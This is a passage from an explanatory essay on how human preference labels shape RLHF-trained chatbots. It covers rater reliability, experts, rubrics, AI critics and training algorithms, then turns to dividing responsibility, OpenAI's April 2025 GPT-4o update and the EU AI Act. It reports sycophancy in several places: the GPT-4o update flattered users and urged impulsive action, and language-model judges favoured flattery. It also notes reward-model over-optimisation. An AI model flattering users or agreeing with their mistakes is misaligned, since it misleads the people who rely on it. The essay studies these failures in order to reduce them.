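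| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Picking the best subset after seeing the results exaggerates the gains somewhat. For Mistral, even a random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which gives an idea of how much results can vary by chance. Still, the filtered data did better in all four cases. Keeping too little data hurt performance, and Lin and colleagues think this is because the reward model learned an oversimplified preference.

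The filter uses only the size of the gap, so it keeps a mislabelled pair if the reward model is confident about it. It also keeps a strong shared bias. If 80% of raters favour the friendly but false answer, the first reward model will give that answer a much higher score, and the filter will keep the pair. If informed raters had brought the split close to even, the filter would discard the pair, along with the evidence that some raters objected. Lin and colleagues tested their reward models for sycophancy and concluded that filtering left such biases roughly unchanged.

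### Trusting some raters more than others

Developers could give more weight to labels from careful raters, but they usually don't know which raters are careful. Measuring a rater's accuracy requires the right answers, which the labels are supposed to supply. Statisticians have had a way around this problem since 1979. They guess the answers, use those guesses to estimate each rater's accuracy, use the accuracies to improve the guesses, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

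Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label the same 100 comparisons. They all agree on 39. On the others, two agree and one is alone.

| Rater | Comparisons on which the rater is alone | Accuracy if the majority is always right | Accuracy after repeated estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 85% | 90% |
| Ben | 19 | 81% | 70% |
| Chloe | 27 | 73% | 60% |

Under the first estimates, Ana has a 33% chance of being right when the other two outvote her. The next round gives her partial credit for those cases and takes some credit away from Ben and Chloe. After many rounds, the estimates settle at the values in the last column, which exactly reproduce the pattern of agreement.

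If Ana now disagrees with the other two raters, either she is right and they are both wrong (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108) or she is wrong and they are both right (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042). Her chance of being right is 0.108 / 0.150, or 72%, so her label outweighs the majority's. This calculation holds only if the raters make their mistakes independently.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply a fuller version to preference labels. Each rater gets a table of probabilities for choosing A, B or a tie when the true answer is A, B or a tie. The chance that t is the true answer is then proportional to

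P(t) × the product, over raters, of P(rater's label | t)

where P(t) is how common that answer is overall. The method discards pairs for which a tie is the most likely answer. It also makes training pay more attention to pairs on which reliable raters agree, although the adjustment is mild. With the scaling coefficient set to 1, a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters still counts nearly 60% as much as a unanimous vote.

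They tested the method on two datasets with two base models, three training methods and three benchmark scores, for 36 comparisons in total. The score rose in 32 of them, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama 3 8B's win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval, a test that uses a language model to judge answers and adjusts for length. Some of the largest gains came on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, a training method that had done very badly on the unweighted labels.

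It is unclear how much of this came from identifying good raters. On MultiPref, the method labeled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a simple average, so it also removed many close comparisons, as Lin and colleagues' filter does. Huang and colleagues found that dropping the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence helped less. But the results on HelpSteer2 are odd, because that dataset does not identify its raters. The researchers instead treated everyone whose label came first in the list as one person, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. They argue that these stand-ins differed systematically, but if the method helps even when its "raters" are mixtures of people, some of the benefit probably has another source.

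The more serious limitation is that reliability here means agreement with an estimated consensus. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are each right 90% of the time on 80 ordinary comparisons. On 20 comparisons about antibiotics, Ana and Ben both believe that antibiotics cure colds, so only Chloe chooses correctly.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72% | 92% |
| Ben | 72% | 92% |
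| Chloe | 92% | 68% |

When Chloe disagrees with the other two, the method assigns a probability of about 98% that she is wrong, although she is right in about three-quarters of those cases. A simple majority vote would also get the antibiotic questions wrong, but it would not reduce Chloe's influence on everything else. Including some comparisons with expert-checked answers would help expose the problem. Questions of taste have no correct answer to check against, and a low score may mean only that a rater's preferences are unusual.

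### Hiring experts

An expert should help most where ordinary raters share a misconception. A pharmacist comparing the two answers about the cold probably wouldn't prefer the one that recommends amoxicillin, but has no special authority on how long the answer should be.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on general chatbot requests, using MultiPref, a dataset in which two raters of each kind labelled every pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

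Chance could produce much of the apparent effect of expertise in those numbers. Ignoring ties, if four equally skilled raters who are each right 82% of the time were split into two pairs, the pairs would still pick opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where both pairs agree internally. The experts in MultiPref certainly varied, since the two assigned to a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. To isolate the effect of expertise, a researcher would need enough raters per item to also compare crowdworkers with other crowdworkers.

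Jha also found that three language models acting as judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The reason is unknown. When a developer reports how well its AI judge agrees with "humans", the result therefore depends partly on whom the developer hired.

In other fields, the comparison gives different results. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* studies hate speech on German TikTok.

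In that 2026 study, an independent expert relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. For a task like this, several ordinary raters can largely replace one expert. In mental health, however, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that experts disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, a difference that averaging their scores cannot resolve.

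Some comparisons require experts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a dataset built by people and AI together, mentions prompts that only an expert could judge. Experts are expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered them $250 an hour for a benchmark covering mathematics and 30 academic subjects, about 17 times the median wage in the union's survey of data workers.

Experts can also disagree almost completely when nobody can check the answer. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study tested whether a preference would hold up by comparing it with the views of the pair that had not taken part in the discussion.

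Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched about 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%, but agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by making strong confidence a better guide to which judgements others would share.

The final benchmark keeps only confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher out of five. It has 92 pairs, and the estimated human agreement with its labels is 77%. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The 77% is therefore for experts judging clear cases, and most of the original comparisons were not clear. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models used few tokens and could not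 search the web. The people and the models might both have done better with more effort.

Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to trace 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of what mattered. Discussion can correct a misreading, but hiring a better-qualified expert would not settle whether novelty matters more than tractability.

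None of these comparisons shows how raters' expertise affects a finished model. Jha expects reward models to inherit the differences between expert and crowd labels but did not train any. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison between a model trained on experts' labels and one trained on crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs.

### Asking a better question

Laux and colleagues' experiment with photographs suggested that clear rules can matter more than qualifications. Chatbot developers have differed in how much guidance they give raters. In its early work, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, while DeepMind, in a 2022 project, asked raters whether a response broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Coyne reads both projects as treating raters' judgements as evidence, so the two approaches can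 serve the same purpose.

Rules can raise agreement even among experts. *Multimodal RewardBench* reports a large improvement in agreement from telling raters to concentrate on major errors and omissions. The instruction works partly by limiting what counts, so a flattering tone might no longer affect the label at all. That helps if raters tend to reward flattery, but it is a drawback if the developer wants them to penalise it.

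Clear rules do not remove every difficult case. Trained annotators on the Skywork project had a structured procedure but still met pairs that were ambiguous or depended on context. Judges may also fail to follow a rubric they are given. Under the TASTE rubric, judges should not focus on how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it. But when language models given this rubric compared two proposals written for the same question, their explanations suggested that the question had driven 42% of their choices.

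The rating form can also let raters reject both responses. Yeh and colleagues recommend a "both are bad" option so that the developer can delete pairs with no sensible winner. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters compared each pair on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with a separate option for "neither response is valid". Raters could not call two responses equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences.

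Chance-corrected agreement among the raw labels was 0.49. Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.84 by keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those were far apart. Discarding labels that disagree raises agreement almost automatically, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. The discarded rater may have been the only one to notice a false statement.

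The raters also wrote down their reasons, which could in principle supply information that a choice alone leaves out. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification before naming the better response, it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A similar model trained to name only the winner scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset had fewer than 7,000 pairs and that raters wrote their reasons in any form they liked, so more structured reasons might work better. A developer could also read the reasons to learn why raters keep choosing friendly answers, a use that RewardBench did not test.

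Recording how strongly raters preferred a response was more useful. Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the rater judged the winner slightly better, better or much better. This raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7. If a rater marks the accurate answer about colds as much better, that label counts three times as much as a slight preference for shorter text, but so would a mistaken label marked much better.

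### Correcting what raters believe about the model

A rater who understands a task perfectly can still misjudge how a model will behave after training on their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who watches a video of the car driving the cliff road perfectly may prefer that route. If the trained car steers less precisely than the one in the video, it will sometimes go over the edge.

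In their theory, raters judge an action by how well they expect the model to act afterwards. The ideal belief is the one whose labels produce the best model that training can actually achieve, which may be far from perfect. If the rater's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained model's expected score falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ sets how much later outcomes count. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point could cost up to 10. The proof covers simple settings in which the model learns each situation separately and the labels contain no noise.

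Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated agent crossing a grid with cliffs. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.9 when the simulated rater knew this and 3.5 when the rater thought it moved at random half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time scored −7.4 when the rater knew this and −8.5 when the rater thought it never did. Accurate beliefs did not always lead to a higher score, since an agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 3.1 when the rater expected no random moves and 1.5 when the rater knew the true rate.

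They also showed people a video of a simulated car driving well or badly, then asked them to compare other pairs of clips. After removing participants who failed attention checks, they had 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the bad driving preferred cautious clips more often than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

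The practical advice is to tell raters about the model's known limits and show them typical examples of its current behaviour. Showing only its successes, or only its failures, would manipulate the labels. Nobody in this study rated text, but the same problem could arise with text. Suppose one response calculates a child's dose of paracetamol and another says to follow the packet. A rater who sees that the calculation is correct may prefer it, not knowing that the model gets one in ten such calculations wrong. Information about the model would help this rater, but it would not correct a rater's false beliefs about medicine, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds.

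### Giving raters an AI assistant

If raters miss errors because checking is hard, a second model could point out the errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one, so the researchers had known errors to test for. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers.

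CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, so a five-minute deadline cannot explain the bugs they missed. McAleese and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

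The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real problems but also contained more false ones. Contractors who edited the critic's draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than the critic did by itself.

OpenAI tried the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic found a problem and a person reviewed the answer with its help, the person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

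The two percentages describe different sets of answers, because the first covers only those the critic had flagged. Suppose it flagged a quarter of all the answers, including every bad one. Raters without critiques would then also find problems in 24% of the flagged answers. The critic would still help choose which answers to recheck, but the comparison does not show how much its explanations improved raters' judgement.

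McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the improved labels, because it was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that a critic might introduce new, consistent biases. Replacing scattered human mistakes with consistent ones could make the model worse, since an error repeated across every label does much more harm in training.

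In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked sentences with an assistant that could show its verdict, its evidence and reasoning, and its confidence. When they saw the verdict with the evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences the assistant had got wrong. But similar displays helped them most when the assistant was right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer may simply defer to the AI.

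One alternative is to have the AI label the items it is confident about and send the rest to people. On sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60% of the time, while unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. If those sentences made up a fifth of all items, sending them to people would raise overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points compared with having the AI label everything.

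Sending items to human raters when the AI has low confidence can lose its benefit if the raters also see the AI's arguments. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a question about whether someone had tried to hide the basis for a financial trade. The AI's confidence was low enough for the question to go to a person. All three unassisted raters correctly answered no, but three others who saw AI-written arguments for both answers all wrongly answered yes, mostly with less confidence. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often it happens.

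Routing also depends on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong. If a language model judge picks a flattering response with high confidence, no person will check that choice.

### Better data or better algorithms

A developer with a limited budget must choose between improving its labels and improving the way it trains on them. Yeh and colleagues' results suggest that the gains from the two can add up, because HH-Clean helped with all four training methods they tried. For reward models, the data seems to matter more than the training method. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama 3 70B scored no more than 60% on a set of difficult chat comparisons after training on any of three older datasets, one of them Anthropic-HH. Trained on HelpSteer2, it scored above 80%. In their own experiment, the choice between two well-tuned types of reward model changed the overall RewardBench score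 by only 0.3 points.

The choice of algorithm can matter a great deal for the policy. Wang and colleagues used the same human labels to train separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B with DPO, PPO and REINFORCE. The last two are reinforcement learning algorithms that rely on a reward model.

| Model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
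| DPO (best version) | 52.9 | 41.0 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE beat DPO by 32 points on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It led by 17 points on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, so REINFORCE's longer answers may account for some of its larger lead on Arena Hard.

Huang and colleagues varied the dataset, the training method and the treatment of the labels, so their experiments allow a more direct comparison. These are their results for Llama 3 8B.

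| Training | MultiPref: AlpacaEval | MultiPref: Arena-Hard | HelpSteer2: AlpacaEval | HelpSteer2: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| DPO with reliability weighting | 38.3 | 46.6 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
| IPO | 42.0 | 51.9 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| SimPO | 60.5 | 36.1 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

With DPO, weighting the raters added 2 to 3 points, and using MultiPref instead of HelpSteer2 added 7 to 9. Changing the algorithm could add 25 points or subtract 29. SimPO had the best AlpacaEval score on one dataset and a very poor Arena-Hard score on the other, so the best algorithm depended on the dataset and the test.

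Language models judged all of these comparisons between policies. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, such judges favoured flattery more than people did, so a higher win rate could partly reflect a more flattering model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also consist of general requests, and neither is designed to measure how often a model agrees with a user who is wrong.

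## How to divide responsibility

Arguments about RLHF often confuse four questions: what caused a fault, who could have prevented it, who deserves blame, and who is liable by law or under a contract. For example, developers, unlike raters, can hire experts, add a "both are bad" option or retrain the reward model. This helps identify who could fix a model that flatters users, but not who caused the flattery or who deserves blame for it.

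Responsibility for a fault can mean having caused it, having been able to prevent it, deserving blame for it or having to answer for it, and each may apply to a different person. Suppose a model recommends antibiotics for a cold because raters with five minutes per task preferred friendly answers. The raters' choices helped cause the fault. The developer could probably have prevented it by including a line about false premises in its guidelines. A manager who knew that the raters were guessing and kept quiet may deserve the most blame. If a regulator asks about the fault, a compliance officer who never saw the raters' labels may have to reply.

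### Many hands

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands" in computing. When many people build a system, the person who acts last before the harm often didn't make the important decision. For example, a rater clicks on response B, but somebody else chose the question, the time limit and the pair of responses.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to machine learning. One group defines the task, another picks a model and a training method, and others test, release and monitor the result. Developers also borrow components that are themselves the work of many hands. The OLMo 3 team, for instance, built half its preference pairs from another company's models. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing a harm to its source a solvable technical problem. Blank and colleagues could trace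 OLMo 3's sycophancy to those pairs only because the developers had published the data.

Nissenbaum follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom people deserve blame for a harm only if they helped to cause it and were at fault in doing so. Being answerable, as the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it, requires a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee, that can make someone explain themselves and may punish them. A company director can be answerable in this sense without having done anything wrong.

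Nissenbaum also warned that people would use computers as scapegoats. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies this to trained models, arguing that a model can take the blame for decisions made by the people and institutions behind it. It contrasts this with what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the blame falls on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Both mistakes can happen with RLHF. Saying "the model is sycophantic" leaves out everyone who trained it. Explaining the sycophancy by saying "people prefer flattery" can shift the blame to raters who had little control over the training.

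### Why there may be no main source

Suppose an experiment measures how often a model agrees with users' mistakes after four kinds of training.

| | Weak optimisation | Strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound labels | 20% | 20% |
| Biased labels | 20% | 65% |

Agreement rises by 45 points, but only when biased labels and strong optimisation occur together. Either sound labels or weaker optimisation would have prevented the whole rise, so critics can attribute all 45 points to the raters or all 45 to the training. Doing both gives a total of 90, twice the actual rise. The question of which is the main source has no useful answer here, because neither has any effect without the other.

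In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such totals, originally for people who gain more by cooperating than they could alone. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions. We start with neither cause, add them one at a time, and record how much each adds to the total. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order.

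| Order | Added by biased labels | Added by strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels first | 0 | 45 |
| Optimisation first | 45 | 0 |
| Average | 22.5 | 22.5 |

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses this method to divide a group's blame among its members and sets three conditions for a fair division. The shares must add up to the total. If two people swap actions, their shares must swap too. And a person who adds more to every group's blame in one scenario than in another must get a larger share in the first. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

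The even split comes from the invented numbers. In the earlier amplification example, biased labels added 9 points even under weak optimisation, so the labels would get 27 points and the optimisation 18.

The shares also depend on how finely one counts the causes. Suppose the labels were biased only because vague guidelines coincided with a tight deadline. There are now three necessary causes, and each gets 15 points. The share for optimisation has fallen from 22.5, although nobody trained the model differently. A company could therefore make itself look less responsible by splitting other parties' contributions into more causes.

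Other methods give different answers. Suppose strong optimisation produces the full rise if either the labels or the reward model's own errors favour flattery, and both do. The Shapley value assigns 30 points to optimisation and 7.5 to each of the others, because the rise requires optimisation but only one of the other two. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's "degree of responsibility" depends instead on how few changes it takes for a cause to make the difference. Removing strong optimisation alone prevents the rise, so optimisation scores 1. Removing the biased labels prevents it only if the reward model's errors are also removed, and vice versa. That takes two changes, so the labels and the errors score one half each. These scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total. As *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains, degrees of responsibility are meant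 for comparing causes across different situations, whereas Shapley shares compare the contributors within one.

Agreeing on how much each party caused would not settle how much each is to blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes general agreement that moral responsibility also depends on intention and knowledge. Raters who sincerely believe that antibiotics cure colds and engineers who ignore a warning about over-optimisation could each get 22.5 points, but the engineers knew more. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner also reduce a person's blame when avoiding the harm would have required a large sacrifice. A rater who refuses to work at an unsafe pace may lose the job, whereas a developer that allows more time loses some money and a few weeks.

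The same 2024 paper also repeats the objection that Shapley shares can assign more blame to people who contribute more to the task. A conscientious rater who labels ten times as many comparisons as a colleague has more influence on the model, including its faults, but nobody would think that rater ten times as guilty.

This method is also hard to use in practice, because dividing a rise between two causes requires four trained models, and dividing it among ten requires 1,024. Only a developer could run even the two-cause version on a commercial model.

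### Who could catch each kind of fault

It is usually easier to work out who could have noticed a fault and done something about it.

| Fault | Who could detect it | Who could prevent or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | The vendor or developer, by repeating items and including some with known answers | Raters, by taking care; the vendor and developer, by allowing enough time |
| Shared bias | The developer, by checking labels against established facts or experts' answers | The developer, by using experts, giving raters reference material or adding corrective comparisons |
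| Vague guidelines | Raters, when a case does not fit; the vendor, if it collects their questions | The developer, by rewriting the guidelines |
| Two bad responses | Raters, on reading them | The developer, by letting raters reject both |
| Reward-model error | The developer, by comparing scores with people's choices on pairs that differ in one feature | The developer, by adding comparisons that isolate the feature |
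| Over-optimisation | The developer, by having people judge new responses during training | The developer, by stopping earlier or collecting fresh labels |
| Release without adequate tests | The developer's testers before release, and users afterwards | Whoever approves the release |

The developer can do something about every fault in the table, while raters can prevent only careless labels, and only if they have enough time. Raters are often the first to notice vague guidelines or pairs in which both responses are bad. Whether the developer hears about these problems depends on the vendor and on whether raters can complain safely.

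Raters can't see a bias they all share, so a developer that never checks for one is more at fault than they are. But the developer's fault also depends on what people knew at the time. A developer training its first chatbot in 2021 might reasonably have overlooked sycophancy. After Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study, that excuse was much weaker.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

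OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April 2025, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* said the GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

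This resembles the Shapley example, where testing either cause alone would also have found no problem. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately but then evaluates the combined model, so it had a chance to catch the interaction. The combined model did well on automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

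Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in that round of testing. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The cause of the fault is still uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurement of how much any of the changes contributed. A Shapley division among the three changes it named would require eight versions of the model. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

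Whatever mixture of changes made the update sycophantic, a decent test for sycophancy would probably have exposed the problem, and only OpenAI could have run one before release. The company also had reason to test for it, since its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. In the company's favour, it reversed the update within days and admitted that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

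Neither account blames paid raters. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users, who were reacting to answers and had not agreed to judge them carefully. OpenAI did not describe what went into the main reward signal. It may have included raters' labels, in which case raters helped restrain the flattery.

OpenAI also promised to treat behavioural faults as a reason to block a release, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to testers' impressions. These are sensible changes, but in Bovens's terms a blog post does not make a company answerable, because the company decides what to disclose and readers cannot require it to say more. The accounts use "we" throughout and do not identify who approved the release.

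### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act now makes some explanations compulsory. Its rules on data quality, however, do not reach most preference labels.

The strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text from July 2026, lists "annotation, labelling" among the steps that developers of these systems must manage properly. Developers must also state what the data are supposed to measure and look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The European Commission's *Annex IV* also requires developers to document their labelling procedures.

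These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, citing late technical standards and higher compliance costs than expected. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, the high-risk rules will start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

Most chatbots will fall outside the high-risk rules even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring credit as examples of high-risk uses. A company that built a CV sorter on a chatbot's model would have to meet the rules for the sorter, but a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about a cold.

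The EU has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which include the models behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of these models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. These duties began on 2 August 2025, with fines possible from a year later, according to the original timetable in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July 2026 amendments did not postpone them.

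*Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain, including the training methods, what the model is designed to optimise for, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned its data. Preference labels are presumably part of that data, but the annex does not mention labelling or require developers to report how often raters agreed, what they earned or how long they had. Only developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must describe their alignment and fine-tuning measures in detail, where applicable.

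A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, goes a little further. In its *Model Documentation Form*, developers describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data", in an answer of about 300 words that also covers how they obtained and selected all their data. One of the form's sample answers describes training on human preferences. Authorities can request this information, but it is not intended for companies that build products on the model, and the public does not see it.

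The public gets a summary instead. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment, but lets developers withhold details of how they curate their data. A private dataset bought from a vendor may need only a general description. A developer that repeated the OLMo 3 pairing would have to identify the two models that wrote the responses. It would not have to reveal the important detail, which is that one model wrote all the chosen responses and the other wrote all the rejected ones.

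Failing to publish a proper summary can cost a developer 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mishcon's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). Open-source developers must publish the summary too, although Article 53 exempts them from the technical documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

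For an ordinary chatbot, then, the Act requires a developer to summarize its training data but sets no accuracy standard for preference labels, so a developer could comply fully even if its raters guessed.

### Standards and contracts

Technical standards are more detailed. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, points to the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality and to ISO/IEC 8183 on the data life cycle. A developer can follow them voluntarily or require its vendor to.

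Contracts can also set duties that the Act leaves out. A developer could require its vendor to keep records of who labelled what, have a share of the items labelled again, and report raters' complaints about the guidelines. Some contracts already forbid raters to use language models, as Mercor says its own do. But a contract usually protects only the parties who sign it. The developer can demand better labels from the vendor, and the vendor can dismiss the rater, but someone who took bad advice from the chatbot has no claim under either contract. A rater also can't enforce a promise of adequate time that appears only in the developer's contract with the vendor.

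### Developers, vendors and raters

Developers should be mainly responsible. They can address every kind of fault in the table, and only they can compare the labels with the finished model's behaviour. Raters normally never learn how their labels affected the model. Developers also decide how much to spend on checking, so they should bear the consequences of spending too little. If they could pass the blame to vendors, they would have less reason to write clear guidelines or pay for enough time.

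There are good reasons why this duty should not replace all the others. A developer cannot watch every rater, and a vendor that suspects its raters of letting a chatbot choose for them has a commercial reason to keep quiet. If vendors never had to answer for this, those that supervised their raters properly would lose business to cheaper ones that did not. A developer that carried all the risk might also protect itself by monitoring raters even more closely and dismissing them on weaker evidence.

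The two positions are compatible if raters are responsible for being honest but not for being right. Raters can promise to read both responses, use their own judgement and admit when they don't know, but not to catch a false medical claim in five minutes without training, or to be right about cases that the guidelines don't cover. They can admit that they don't know only if the form has an option for it.

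Vendors control the conditions under which raters work for developers, so they should be responsible for checking the qualifications they advertise, setting workable time limits, and reporting problems to the developer, even when the report makes their own labels look worse. They should also give raters accused of cheating a chance to reply.

At present, raters have the least control but answer most directly for their work. A vendor can check a rater's output every day and end the job within a week, while outsiders usually can't inspect a developer's guidelines, labels or reasons for releasing a model.

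Holding the developer responsible also leaves a version of the many-hands problem inside the company. One team writes the guidelines, another trains the reward model, and a third runs the tests, and each can reasonably assume that another team is checking for flattery. A developer could reduce this risk by naming one person who must approve the guidelines, another who must approve the reward signals, and a third who must record why a release went ahead over testers' objections. If there had been such a record of the GPT-4o decision, an investigator could have asked the person who wrote it what they knew and why they found the favourable numbers more convincing than the testers' doubts.
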